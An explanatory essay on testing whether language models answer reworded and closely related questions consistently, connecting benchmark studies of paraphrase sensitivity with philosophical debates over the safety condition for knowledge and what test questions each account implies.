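# Testing language model answers on reworded and similar questions

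## What does one correct answer to one wording show?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. When that text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. Researchers test a model's knowledge by asking it questions whose answers they already have and counting how many it gets right. Most of these tests ask each question once, in a single wording. To test a model on reworded and similar questions, researchers also ask the same question in other words, or ask closely similar questions, and check whether the answers stay correct.

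In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, correctly answered "Greek" to a factual question but answered "film" and "English" to two rewordings of the same question. A test with one wording per question would have missed this inconsistency. In another case, the answer changed from a correct "Spanish" to "unknown". Chance does not explain these changes, because the researchers had switched off randomness in the model's output. They had also used a second model, DeepSeek-V3, to check that the rewordings kept the original meaning.

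The paraphrases came from a generator that Yu and colleagues had trained to find wordings on which models fail. The case therefore shows that such failures happen, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet one. The check on meaning is also imperfect. On questions from another test, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87 percent of the generator's paraphrases, while people who judged a sample accepted 83 percent, so a few paraphrases that change the meaning probably pass the check. Of the two wrong answers, "English" is at least the same kind of thing as "Greek", but "Film" is not, which suggests that the model took the new wording to ask about something else.

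### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that research groups share to compare models. Each item has a question in its original wording and a reference answer, which the test counts as correct. The tester runs the model on every item, grades each answer and reports the average, usually as accuracy, the fraction of answers that are correct.

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when a question has four options, a model with no relevant information still picks the right one about one time in four. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six well-known four-option benchmarks, and six of the models averaged 24 percent. The prompt, the full text that the model receives, listed the options by number and told the model to reply with a number. The most probable next piece of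 text counted as the model's choice. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used a stricter rule when selecting questions for a benchmark. It presented each wording with its options in eight different orders and counted the wording as answered only if the model chose correctly in all eight. With four options, random picking would pass that test about once in 65,000 tries.

Other benchmarks use open-ended questions, so the tester needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference. Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, used exact matching against a list of accepted names for one of their datasets. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, accepted an answer if it contained the reference or the reference contained it. Under this rule, "Niger" would count as correct when the reference is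 "Nigeria". Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had four language models grade each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed. For mathematics questions, they treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer.

These rules matter more when a test has several wordings per question, because a strict rule can count an answer as changed when only its form differs. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a grader that compares two answers with each other. It treats "ten" and "10" as equal and tolerates a difference of 5 percent or 0.5 between numbers, whichever is larger, but requires years to match exactly. The "not attempted" grade also matters, because a model that answers "Greek" to one wording and declines to answer another has not contradicted itself, even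 though it has been unhelpful.

### From a right answer to knowledge

Readers may take an accuracy of 80 percent to mean that the model knows 80 percent of the material, and each correct answer to mean that it knows that particular fact. Lauriola and colleagues state the expectation behind this reading, which is that a model that can answer "What is the capital of Italy?" should also be able to answer "Can you tell me what's the capital of Italy?" If it fails on one, it probably lacks the knowledge and should fail on the other.

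They compared this expectation with the behaviour of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, on 5,518 factual questions in five equivalent wordings each. Mixtral got every wording right for 621 questions, every wording wrong for 4,029, and some right and some wrong for the other 868. It gave 5,149 correct answers in total, of which 3,105, or 60 percent, were to questions it got right in all five wordings. Concluding from one correct answer that the other four would also be correct would therefore have been wrong two times in five. Wrong answers were a better guide, since about 90 percent of them were to questions that Mixtral missed in every wording, although this is largely because the questions were hard for it overall. Newer models also change their answers when questions are reworded, at rates that depend heavily on the model and the subject.

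How much a correct answer proves is debatable when the same model fails on a paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues take it as strong evidence that the model has the information but fails to retrieve it reliably, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when the question is open-ended. Even if the model has narrowed the answer to a city, there are thousands of possibilities. This argument is convincing for an obscure name or a long number, but weaker when a few candidates stand out. A model whose only information about France is its most famous city will name the capital correctly, and a model that has worked out only that a question asks for a language has a fair chance of being right if it guesses a common one.

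Choi raises a different worry, that a model may answer correctly only because it has memorised the answer to a particular phrasing. Benchmarks are public, and their items can end up in training data. Memorisation would explain why a model succeeds on the original wording and fails on a paraphrase. But Faghih and colleagues also found many cases of the reverse, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. As a precaution, *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) counts a fact as one a model can reliably produce only if the model correctly answers both the original question and an independent paraphrase.

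### Why the answer can change

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on all the text so far, including the exact wording of the question. Suppose that after one wording "Greek" has a probability of 55 percent and "English" 40 percent. If the program always takes the most probable token, it answers "Greek" every time. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, it answers "English" about 40 percent of the time for the same wording. Now suppose a paraphrase shifts the probabilities slightly, to 45 percent for "Greek" and 50 percent for "English". A program that always takes the most probable token would then answer "English" every time.

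Yu and colleagues looked for such a shift inside Qwen2.5-3B. The model processes text in 36 successive layers, and they converted its internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next token. They then calculated

Δ = log p(correct) − log p(wrong),

where the two probabilities belong to the first token of the correct answer and the first token of the wrong answer that the paraphrase had drawn. A positive Δ means that the model leans towards the correct answer. Under the original wording of the "Greek" question the lean towards the correct answer grew in the later layers. Under both paraphrases the later layers shifted towards the wrong one.

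Sampling can change a model's answer even when the wording stays the same. In *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025), researchers repeatedly gave chatbots the same questions from the Japanese licensing examination for dietitians. Average scores could be similar across sessions, but the chatbots often got different questions right each time. These were older systems, but in any system, the average score can stay stable while the answers to individual questions change.

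A tester who wants to study wording therefore has to separate its effects from those of random sampling. Yu and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues did this by switching sampling off. The alternative is to leave it on and ask the same question many times, which shows only how steady the model is under that wording. Xu and colleagues selected 995 questions that a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had answered correctly in 30 samples out of 30. They then added misleading material to the prompt, such as remarks from other supposed AI agents who agreed on a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. Misleading material is a harsher test than a paraphrase, so this result doesn't directly measure the effect of rewording, but it does show that a model can answer questions correctly every time under one prompt and still get most of them wrong under another.

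### Paraphrases, sibling questions and implied questions

A common approach in the study of meaning identifies a question with the set of its possible complete answers, so two wordings express the same question when they have the same set. A complete answer is a statement that settles the matter. "Is 97 prime?" has two, that 97 is prime and that it is not. "What is the capital of Italy?" has one for each candidate city, such as that Rome is the capital or that Milan is. "It is not Milan" is true but only a partial answer, since it leaves the other cities open.

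Two questions can share a correct answer without being equivalent. "What is the capital of Italy?" and "Which city hosted the 1960 Summer Olympics?" both have the short answer "Rome", but the full answers state different facts, and a person can easily know one and not the other. Lauriola and colleagues count two questions as equivalent when both seek the same information and every correct answer to one is also correct for the other. If one-word answers were allowed, the second condition alone would make the two questions about Rome equivalent.

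A resemblant question is the same as the original question, or close to it, in respects the tester has stated. The original and its resemblant questions form a question set. Testers can run three tests on such sets, and these find different faults.

The correct answer to "Is 97 prime?" is yes. A paraphrase test adds other wordings, such as "Is 97 a prime number?" If the model answers yes to one and no to the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can see this without knowing whether 97 is prime. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes a test of agreement, so most studies also compare each answer with the reference answer.

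A sibling question resembles the original but asks something else and may have a different correct answer. "Is 91 prime?" is a sibling of "Is 97 prime?", and its correct answer is no, because 91 is 7 times 13. A model that says yes to any number without an obvious small divisor will be right about 97 in every paraphrase and wrong about 91. The error about 91 casts doubt on the method or grounds that produced the answer about 97, although it doesn't contradict that answer. Philosophers have a related condition for knowledge called safety, which a belief meets if it could not easily have been false.

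An implication test uses a question whose answer follows logically from the answer to the original question. If 97 is prime, then 7 does not divide it, so a model that says yes to both "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 97 divisible by 7?" has contradicted itself. Passing the test proves less than failing it, since a model can know that 7 does not divide 97 without knowing that 97 is prime. Some related facts do not follow logically. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. The second fact is likely given the first, but a footballer can live outside his team's city. The neighbouring questions in the study by Xu and colleagues also range from logical implications to looser thematic associations, so an error on one of them may be a contradiction or only a gap in knowledge.

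### History before 2022

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues tested language models for factual knowledge by turning facts from databases into sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Germany is __". They counted a fact as known if the model filled the blank correctly. Fierro and colleagues point out that one successful wording is enough under this procedure. Also in 2019, Gan and Ng paraphrased questions from SQuAD, a benchmark in which the model finds the answer in a given passage, and the accuracy of the systems they tested dropped substantially.

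In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method that borrows from ordinary software testing to test language software. It includes the invariance test, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should make no difference and checks that the output stays the same. A paraphrase test is an invariance test in which the tester rewords the input.

Elazar and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2021 by giving models several paraphrases of the same factual query. The answers often conflicted. Fierro and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that completes "The capital of Germany is __" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with Hamburg. Under Petroni's procedure, that model would count as knowing the capital. From 2021 on, some researchers required correct answers across paraphrases before saying that a model knew a fact, and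 others also required correct answers about the fact's logical consequences.

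## Which other questions bear on whether an answer is known?

Philosophers who study knowledge also debate what a person must get right besides the answer itself, because a true belief can be a matter of luck. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a woman looks at a clock that reads noon and concludes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers agree that she does not know the time. Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous in 1963, and philosophers have argued ever since about which kind of luck rules out knowledge.

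One popular view is that knowledge requires safety, meaning that a person knows something only if she could not easily have got it wrong. The hard part is deciding whether this requirement covers only the belief she actually holds or also answers she could have given to other questions.

### The safety condition

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the main defenders of this condition are Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. In Williamson's words, someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case".

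Philosophers make this more exact with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A nearby world differs little from the actual one. In one nearby world, for example, the woman looked at the clock a minute earlier. In the formula below, S is a person, p is a proposition (what a statement expresses, which is either true or false), and the basis B is the method or grounds S uses to form the belief.

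> S's belief that p, on basis B, has basic safety if and only if p is true in every nearby world where S believes p on basis B.

The woman's belief fails this condition because the clock has stopped. In a nearby world she looks at the clock at 11:59, still reads noon, and believes something false. A working clock would have shown 11:59 then, so in every nearby world where it led her to believe it was noon, it would be noon.

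The comparison has to keep the basis of the belief fixed. Otherwise, a world in which the woman guessed the time would count against her knowing it from a good clock. Worlds in which she forms no belief about the time don't count either. Similarly, a man who sees a car approaching can know that it is coming, even if he could easily have been watching a squirrel and formed no belief about the car.

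Of the three defenders of safety, Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any nearby world, while Pritchard allows a few as long as none occurs in the very closest worlds. Williamson also denies that anyone can use safety to find out whether a person knows, because he thinks deciding which cases are similar already involves a judgement about knowledge. Pritchard wants a condition that does not depend on such a judgement.

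A safe belief can still fall short of knowledge. Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, describes a prisoner who believes that a coin is an oracle. The coin lands tails, and he concludes from that alone that he will still be in prison tomorrow night. The prison has maximum security, so he could not easily have been wrong, but he does not know that he will still be there. Ball therefore treats safety as a requirement for knowledge, not a full definition of it.

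### Beliefs that could not have been false

Basic safety does not rule out lucky beliefs in mathematics. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, describes Paige, who types 12 × 13 into a calculator and reads 156. The calculator is faulty and produces numbers at random, so Paige was lucky and does not know the product. But 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, so there is no world in which she believes this and is wrong, and her belief is safe. The same is true of any belief in a necessary truth, however the person came to hold it.

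Robert Nozick proposed that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false, a condition called sensitivity. Sosa, who defended safety instead, objected that sensitivity makes little sense for truths that could not have been false. Roland and Cogburn (2011), in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, replied that safety does no better, because a belief in a necessary truth satisfies both conditions automatically.

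Pritchard at first avoided the problem by limiting his account to contingent truths, those that could have been false. Hirvelä objects with a case from John Greco about a colour-blind man, Fred, who looks at a frog and believes that it is green. For evolutionary reasons every frog in the area is green, and frogs from elsewhere could not easily have got there. The frog's colour is contingent, yet Fred's belief is true in every nearby world. He still doesn't know the colour, because he can't tell green from red. The problem therefore arises for any truth that holds in all nearby worlds, whether or not it is necessary.

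Hirvelä also gives a reason to look beyond the belief itself. Suppose a football team wins 2–0 but in most nearby worlds wins by more. The exact score could easily have been different, but the team's fans were not lucky, because something at least as good would have happened anyway. So to judge whether an event was lucky, we have to look at similar events that might have happened instead. In Paige's case, those are the other answers the calculator might have shown her.

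### Widening the condition

Pritchard's later proposal keeps the basis fixed and lets the proposition vary.

Under the same-basis definition, S's belief that p, formed on basis B, is safe if and only if every belief S forms on basis B in any nearby world is true.

This leaves out the few exceptions Pritchard allows. Paige now fails because in some nearby worlds the calculator shows 157 and she believes that 12 × 13 = 157. Fred also fails, because he could easily have looked at something red and believed it was green.

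Williamson lets both the proposition and the basis vary, but only a little.

> Under the close-propositions definition, S's belief that p, on basis B, is safe if and only if, in every nearby world where S believes a proposition close to p on a basis close to B, that proposition is true.

This excludes mistakes about unrelated subjects, but Williamson does not define closeness between propositions. Hirvelä tries several definitions for him. One is that two propositions are close when the same sentence can express both, as "The deer is behind the rock" expresses different propositions at different times. But "12 × 13 = 156" never expresses a falsehood, so under this definition no false proposition would be close to Paige's belief. Another is that two propositions are close when one is true in a world near a world where the other is true. This also fails, because 12 × 13 = 157 is true in no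 world. Williamson can leave closeness undefined, since he never meant safety to settle cases on its own, but then safety does little to explain why Paige's other possible answers count against her.

Ball uses questions to decide which propositions are related. The question whether p has two complete answers, p and not-p.

When safety is defined relative to the question whether p, S's belief that p is safe if and only if, in every nearby world where S believes either p or not-p, the belief S holds there is true.

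Ball applies this to a mathematician who lets a coin decide whether she believes Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The coin lands heads, and she believes the theorem. If it had landed tails, she would have wrongly believed that the theorem is false, so her belief is unsafe even though the theorem could not have been false. Paige's belief is unsafe too if, on reading 157, she would also have concluded that the product is not 156.

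Roland and Cogburn's main example is a counterexample to this version. Sam's neighbour has damaged Sam's calculator, which now reports that every number is prime. Sam picks 131,071 at random, and the calculator correctly reports that it is prime. He does not know this, because he would have believed the same about any number he entered. But his belief is safe on the question whether 131,071 is prime, because the calculator never reports that a number is not prime, so he was in no danger of believing that 131,071 is not.

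In a more ambitious reply, Ball widens the question. "131,071 is prime" is also a partial answer to "Which numbers are prime?", and Sam could easily have believed a false answer to that question. If he had entered 131,073, which is 3 times 43,691, he would have believed it was prime.

Under the salient-question definition of safety, S's belief in p is safe if and only if, in every nearby world where S believes some answer to the question that p saliently answers, that answer is true.

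The wider question includes all siblings of the question Sam asked, such as "Is 131,073 prime?" Ball admits that the word "saliently" leaves open which question is relevant, and he gives no measure of how alike two questions must be. The relevant question might depend on the conversation among the people judging Sam, or on Sam's own situation. If it depends on the conversation, the same belief could count as knowledge in one discussion but not in another. Ask Zaar (2025) argues in *Does Safety Entail Context-Sensitivity?* that accepting safety does not strictly commit anyone to that result.

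Ball also has a more modest reply, which keeps the narrow question and accepts that Sam's belief is safe. Safety is only one requirement for knowledge, so Sam can fail to know for some other reason, like the prisoner with the coin. This reply is consistent, but it no longer explains Sam's ignorance by the errors he nearly made, and those errors seem to be what is wrong with his method.

### Methods and subjects of inquiry

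Hirvelä restricts both the methods and the questions that count. A method counts only if it is virtuous, meaning that it is a stable disposition to reach true beliefs and avoid false ones about a certain range of matters in suitable circumstances. Trusting a calculator is a virtuous method because calculators are generally reliable, so Paige used a virtuous method even though her calculator was faulty.

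Two beliefs come from the same virtuous method only if three conditions hold. The methods that produced them must be equally reliable over the same range of propositions and circumstances. Those methods must also use the same faculty, such as vision or memory. Finally, each belief must arise in circumstances where the other's method is reliable.

A case from Alvin Goldman illustrates these requirements. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that a dog is in front of him. If the dachshund had not been there, a wolf would have been, and Oscar would have mistaken it for a dog. Most people think Oscar knows he is looking at a dog. Hirvelä agrees, because seeing a large animal with pointed ears is a different circumstance from seeing a small one with floppy ears, and Oscar is reliable only in the second. Mistaking the wolf for a dog would therefore involve a different method from the one Oscar uses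 with the dachshund.

Restricting the method is not enough by itself. Suppose Sofia looks at a bowl of fruit, points at an apple and believes that it is an apple. The apples are real, but all the other fruit is plastic that would fool anyone. Hirvelä holds that Sofia does not know it is an apple, since she could easily have pointed at a plastic orange. But Sofia does know that the bowl is on the table, and she forms both beliefs by the same method, good eyesight. Hirvelä uses the subject of Sofia's inquiry to explain why the plastic orange doesn't count against her belief about the bowl.

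A person's belief about her subject of inquiry is globally safe if and only if, in most nearby possible worlds and all of the closest ones, every proposition about that subject that she believes by the same virtuous method is true.

Hirvelä suggests finding Q by asking what the person is trying to find out, given her practical interests. If Sofia is making a fruit salad, she wants to know what is in the bowl, and her belief about the apple is unsafe. If she cares only whether the bowl contains any apples, she could not easily have been wrong. Hirvelä accepts that in this case there is some pressure to say she knows.

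The same flexibility makes Sam's case uncertain. If Sam wants only to learn whether 131,071 is prime, no false belief on that subject was nearby, and global safety gives the same unwelcome result as Ball's narrow question. Global safety counts his belief as unsafe only if his inquiry includes other numbers, and Roland and Cogburn's description of a random check leaves that open.

None of the people in the following table has knowledge, so a fully successful condition would make every belief unsafe.

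| Condition | Stopped clock: "It is noon" | Random calculator: "12 × 13 = 156" | Calculator that calls every number prime: "131,071 is prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Same basis | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Close propositions | Unsafe | Unsafe if "12 × 13 = 157" is close | Unsafe if "131,073 is prime" is close |
| Question whether p | Unsafe | Unsafe if reading 157 would lead Paige to reject 156 | Safe |
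| Salient question | Unsafe | Unsafe if the question is "What is 12 × 13?" | Unsafe if the question is "Which numbers are prime?" |
| Global safety | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe if Sam's inquiry includes other numbers |

### The generality problem

Pritchard's condition does best in the table, but its results depend on how one describes the basis of a belief. Paige's basis could be described as using this particular calculator, using a calculator, or using her eyes. A very broad description, such as "using her eyes", lets any nearby visual mistake count against her, and by that standard hardly anyone knows anything. A very narrow one, such as "reading 156 from this screen after entering 12 × 13", leaves no room for error and makes her belief safe again. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the generality problem.

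Hirvelä gives the example of a man named Tom, who has a box of thermometers that he reasonably trusts. He takes one at random, reads 38.2 °C and correctly believes that this is his temperature. Every other thermometer in the box gives a plausible but false reading. Tom could easily have been wrong if the basis of his belief is reading a thermometer from the box, but not if it is reading the one working thermometer.

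Pritchard's remarks about another case suggest the narrower description. He argues that someone who consults a working clock can know the time even if the clock might easily have been broken, because we should compare only cases in which the clock works. By the same reasoning, Tom's belief would be safe, but Hirvelä thinks that result is wrong. The intuition is weaker here than in Paige's case, because Tom's thermometer did measure his temperature.

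Hirvelä answers that a theory of knowledge needs to identify only virtuous methods, so it needs no general rule for telling all methods apart. This makes the task smaller, but the dachshund case shows that some difficulty remains. Wolves count as outside the relevant circumstances partly because Oscar makes mistakes about them. A critic could ask why composite numbers do not fall outside Sam's relevant circumstances for the same reason. If they did, his belief about 131,071 would be safe.

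Other cases suggest that a belief can meet all these conditions without being knowledge. Roland and Cogburn imagine that Sam's calculator is broken, but a benevolent demon makes it show only correct answers. Using it, Sam would form no false belief in nearby worlds, whatever the question. Defenders of safety could try to let the demon's answers vary between worlds. But Pritchard and Williamson both hold that a basis includes facts outside the person's mind, so they would have to explain why the demon's reliability is not one of those facts.

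Pritchard also requires that a true belief result from the person's own cognitive abilities. He introduced this requirement for the case of a man who reads a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match each reading, so that the facts change to fit the belief. Roland and Cogburn reply that no one can change whether 131,071 is prime, so the demon has to fit Sam's belief to the facts, which is the right way round. Because Sam also does exactly what he would do with a working calculator, they conclude that he knows in both cases or in neither. One could accept that he knows in both, since a demon who never errs is as dependable as a sound circuit.

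In *Saving safety from counterexamples*, Grundmann defends a version of safety that depends on the method. In *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn (2024) argue that Pritchard's condition still fails for necessary truths, even with the ability requirement and when he recasts safety as a condition against risk instead of luck.

*Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds* (Melchior, 2020) describes René, who in 1950 belongs to a cult that believes whatever is written in a certain old document. The document lists, without proofs, every theorem that Pierre de Fermat proved, along with Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had yet proved. All the theorems are true, so René could not have formed a false belief from the document, yet he does not seem to know Fermat's Last Theorem. A defender of safety could answer that the document might easily have contained a falsehood,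 since Fermat also believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime, which is false when n is 5. But Melchior can stipulate that the document could not easily have contained one. His solution is to consider impossible worlds, in which mathematical truths are false. For safety, this works only if some impossible worlds count as close to the actual one, and he admits that some philosophers will not accept that.

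### When a wider question asks too much

In other cases, a wider condition rules out knowledge that a person seems to have. Bernecker (2018) argues in *Against global method safety* that one method can produce a safe belief about a rough matter and an unsafe belief about a more precise one. Zhao (2022) discusses Bernecker's example in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*. Mia walks into a bar full of football fans and asks a customer about a World Cup match that ended an hour ago. The customer knows it was a draw and tells her. The fans are reliable about who won, lost or drew, but they often get the scores wrong. The match ended 2–2, and the customer could easily have told Mia it ended 1–1.

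Mia seems to know that the match was a draw. But she relied on the word of a customer in that bar, and on the same basis she could easily have formed a false belief about the score. Her belief is therefore unsafe under Pritchard's condition, and also under Williamson's if the two propositions are close.

Zhao considers two replies. One is to include what the customer told Mia in the basis for her belief. Her basis is then a customer's statement that the match was a draw, and no nearby false belief rests on that. The problem is that the same reply also works for Sam and Paige, because a calculator's report that 131,071 is prime never leads to a false belief either.

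The other reply is that two propositions are close only if they always answer the same question. "The score was 1–1" answers "What was the exact final score?", while "The match was a draw" does not. This gives the right result for Mia, but it conflicts with Ball's treatment of Sam, which needed partial answers to connect "131,071 is prime" with "Which numbers are prime?". "The match was a draw" also partly answers the question about the score, since it rules out 2–1 and 3–0. If partial answers count in both cases, Mia loses her knowledge, and if they count in neither, Sam's belief becomes safe.

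Sam's wider question covers other numbers, while Mia's asks for more detail about the same match. A rule that counts equally detailed questions about other things but excludes more detailed questions about the same thing would give the expected result in both cases, though it would need a separate defence. The rule also fits how people ordinarily judge such cases. They accept that someone can know who won a match without knowing the score, but they wouldn't say that someone who would call any number prime knows that 131,071 is prime.

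Bernecker draws a further problem from the Wason selection task, a psychology experiment in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if this, then that". Success rates vary widely with the subject of the rule, even though the reasoning required is the same. If reasoning about conditionals is a single method, a person's failure on one subject would threaten her success on another. Bernecker concludes that knowledge does not require this kind of safety and depends instead on an explanatory link between the fact and the way the method produced the belief.

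### Zhao's dilemma

Zhao uses a pair of cases to argue that no choice of relevant propositions can work. In the first, from José Zalabardo, Roger correctly believes that the British intelligence service MI6 does not keep a secret collection of brains in vats, because his friend Novak, who works there, told him so. Novak is reliable on every other subject, but he wrongly believes that the collection exists, and the lie he told Roger to hide it happens to be true.

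Roger seems lucky, since Novak's attempt to mislead him failed only because Novak was wrong. But Roger could not easily have formed a false belief about MI6, because the technology for such brains does not exist, and Novak would have told him the truth on all other subjects. He could easily have been wrong only about Novak himself. If Roger had asked, Novak would have said that he believed his own statement, and Roger would have accepted it. A defender of safety who wants to count Roger's belief as unsafe must therefore treat "Novak believes this" as a relevant proposition.

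The second case adapts one by Jennifer Lackey. Stella teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She prepared the lesson from reliable sources, but she rejects evolution because of her religious faith, and her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Most philosophers accept that the pupils gain knowledge from her. But they too could easily have formed a false belief about whether their teacher believes the lesson. Treating such beliefs as relevant would mean that the pupils do not know what she taught them, while treating them as irrelevant would mean that Roger's belief is safe.

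An obvious objection is that Roger relies on what Novak believes, while the pupils rely on the curriculum. Zhao answers by changing the case so that the pupils trust Stella because their parents have told them she knows everything she teaches. This removes the difference but makes it less clear that the pupils have knowledge.

Someone might instead deny that Roger was lucky, since he could not easily have been wrong. Zhao compares him with a man whose colleague tells him that a sushi restaurant is closed. The colleague is lying, because an outdated map has led him to believe it is open, but the restaurant is closed. Here too, bad luck is cancelled out by good luck, since the man is lied to but the lie happens to be true. The comparison is imperfect, because the restaurant might easily have been open, whereas MI6 could not easily have had the brains.

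Ball's approach gives the expected result for the pupils. What MI6 keeps is a different question from what Novak believes, and questions about human evolution are different from questions about Stella's beliefs, so no nearby error is relevant in either case. Roger's belief is also safe on this approach, but Ball can say that Roger lacks knowledge for another reason. Zhao's dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to philosophers who expect safety to exclude every lucky belief than to those who treat it as one of several requirements.

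Zhao's later article, *Safety and Future Dependence* (2025), raises a problem that does not depend on which propositions are relevant. One millisecond before Abraham Lincoln dies, a citizen believes that Lincoln is President. Lincoln could easily have died a millisecond earlier, so the belief is unsafe. If Lincoln had lived longer, the same belief at the same moment would have been safe. What the citizen knows now would then depend on what happens next, which Zhao finds implausible.

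### Similarity that runs one way

Dutant and Rosenkranz, in *Safety's Coordination Problems*, call the beliefs similar to a given belief its epistemic counterparts. On every version of safety, they say, a belief is safe if and only if all its counterparts are true, but the versions differ over what makes two beliefs counterparts. Dutant and Rosenkranz mention the beliefs' topic, their circumstances and how the person reached them, and they doubt that any formula can combine these factors.

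Their main objection concerns symmetry. If one belief is similar to another, the second is equally similar to the first. Suppose a woman knows that the building in front of her has a door and wrongly believes that it is a barn. She combines the two and falsely concludes that it is a barn with a door. Her mistake should not stop her from knowing that the building has a door.

Defenders of safety still have a reason to link the beliefs. Nobody should be able to turn a belief that falls short of knowledge into knowledge by joining it to another belief and then separating the two. The simplest way to prevent this is to count every counterpart of either belief as a counterpart of the combined belief, so that an error near either one is also near the combination. But the belief about the door is then a counterpart of the belief about the barn with a door, and by symmetry the reverse also holds.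 The false conclusion therefore makes the belief about the door unsafe. Dutant and Rosenkranz look for a weaker link that avoids this result and argue that safety cannot provide one.

They suggest that a one-way relation might do better, such as one on which a belief's counterparts are all the beliefs at least as normal as it is. Suppose an ordinary person sees her hands, while the victim of a perfect illusion has no hands but believes she does. The victim's false belief is less normal, so it is not a counterpart of the ordinary person's belief and does not count against it. The ordinary person's belief is still a counterpart of the victim's. If relevance between questions works the same way, a mistake on an ordinary question could count against an answer to a strange one, but not the other way around.

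Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, would stop asking whether single beliefs are safe. Piller argues that philosophers have confused safe beliefs with people who are safe from error, and that only the second matters. People want to be able to reach "right answers, whatever they are, to questions of interest", and they can if they are sensitive enough to the relevant distinctions. This gives a simple explanation of the difference between Sam and Mia. Sam's calculator responds to primes and composites in the same way, while the fans in the bar can tell a draw from a win even though they confuse 1–1 with 2–2. Piller's account still leaves open which distinctions are relevant, since that depends on what the person wants to know.

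## What tests do these accounts imply for a language model?

Each account of safety implies a different set of questions that a model should answer correctly before a tester concludes that the model knows an answer. The item "Is 97 prime?" (reference answer "yes") shows how much these sets differ.

Safety is a condition on beliefs, and many philosophers doubt that a language model has any. A tester can avoid that dispute by considering a user who believes whatever the model answers. The user's belief is false whenever the model's answer is false, so the questions that test the model's answers also test the user's beliefs.

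### Question sets for one item

Basic safety implies no test for the answer that 97 is prime, because that answer could not have been false. Even a model that picks yes or no at random satisfies basic safety whenever it picks yes.

Under Ball's simple version, which concerns whether 97 is prime, a "no" in a nearby case also counts as an error. The tester therefore needs paraphrases, such as "Is 97 a prime number?" and "Does 97 have exactly two positive divisors?" If the model samples its answers, the tester should ask each one several times; a model that picks at random will soon answer "no" and fail.

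A model that answers yes to everything passes all of these. The tester could catch it by asking "Is 97 composite?", which has the same two possible complete answers as the original question but switches which one "yes" stands for. This doesn't catch a model that treats every number as prime, like Sam's broken calculator. It correctly answers no, and rewording the question can't expose it because 97 is prime. To find the bias, the tester has to ask about a number that isn't prime, such as 91.

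Ball's wider version, in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, includes these sibling questions by treating the answer as a partial answer to "Which numbers are prime?". Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a similar check for programs that identify birds in photographs. If a program correctly labels a gull over water, the tester puts a warbler against the same background. If the program still answers "gull", it was relying on the water.

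Whether a test exposes a fault depends on which siblings the tester chooses. Of the 90 two-digit numbers, 21 are prime, so a model that labels them all prime gets 69 wrong. A model that labels a number prime unless 2, 3 or 5 divides it gets only 49, 77 and 91 wrong. A tester who picks a few two-digit numbers at random will probably miss this second fault, but one who considers which shortcuts a model might use will find it immediately.

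Pritchard's same-basis condition covers every answer the model produces by the same process, whatever the subject. If the process is "asking this model", the condition also covers answers about footballers' birthdays, and one invented birthday counts against the answer about 97. If the process is trying small divisors in turn, the condition covers only answers the model reaches that way.

Under the condition in *Global Safety*, the set of questions to test depends on what the user wants to find out. A pupil who has to list the primes below 100 also needs a correct answer about 91. A programmer looking for a prime close to 100 needs correct answers about 99, 101 and 103. Someone settling a bet about 97 needs only one answer, so the tester needs only paraphrases of that question. Benchmarks rarely record why anyone would ask their questions, so a tester who follows Hirvelä has to supply a purpose.

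| Account | What to ask besides the original wording | Result for a model that calls every number prime |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety | Nothing | Passes |
| Question whether p | Paraphrases | Passes |
| Salient question | Siblings about other numbers | Fails |
| Same basis | Anything the model answers by the same process | Fails, unless the process is described so narrowly that it covers only 97 |
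| Global safety | Anything else the user is trying to find out | Fails if the user needs to know about other numbers |

### Errors that should not count

A wide question set can also make a test too strict. Suppose a model answers 156 to "What is 12 × 13?" in every wording, but gets many products of seven-digit numbers wrong. Both tasks fall under "What are the products of whole numbers?", so a tester who took that as the salient question would conclude that the model does not know 12 × 13, and would have to conclude the same about almost all people.

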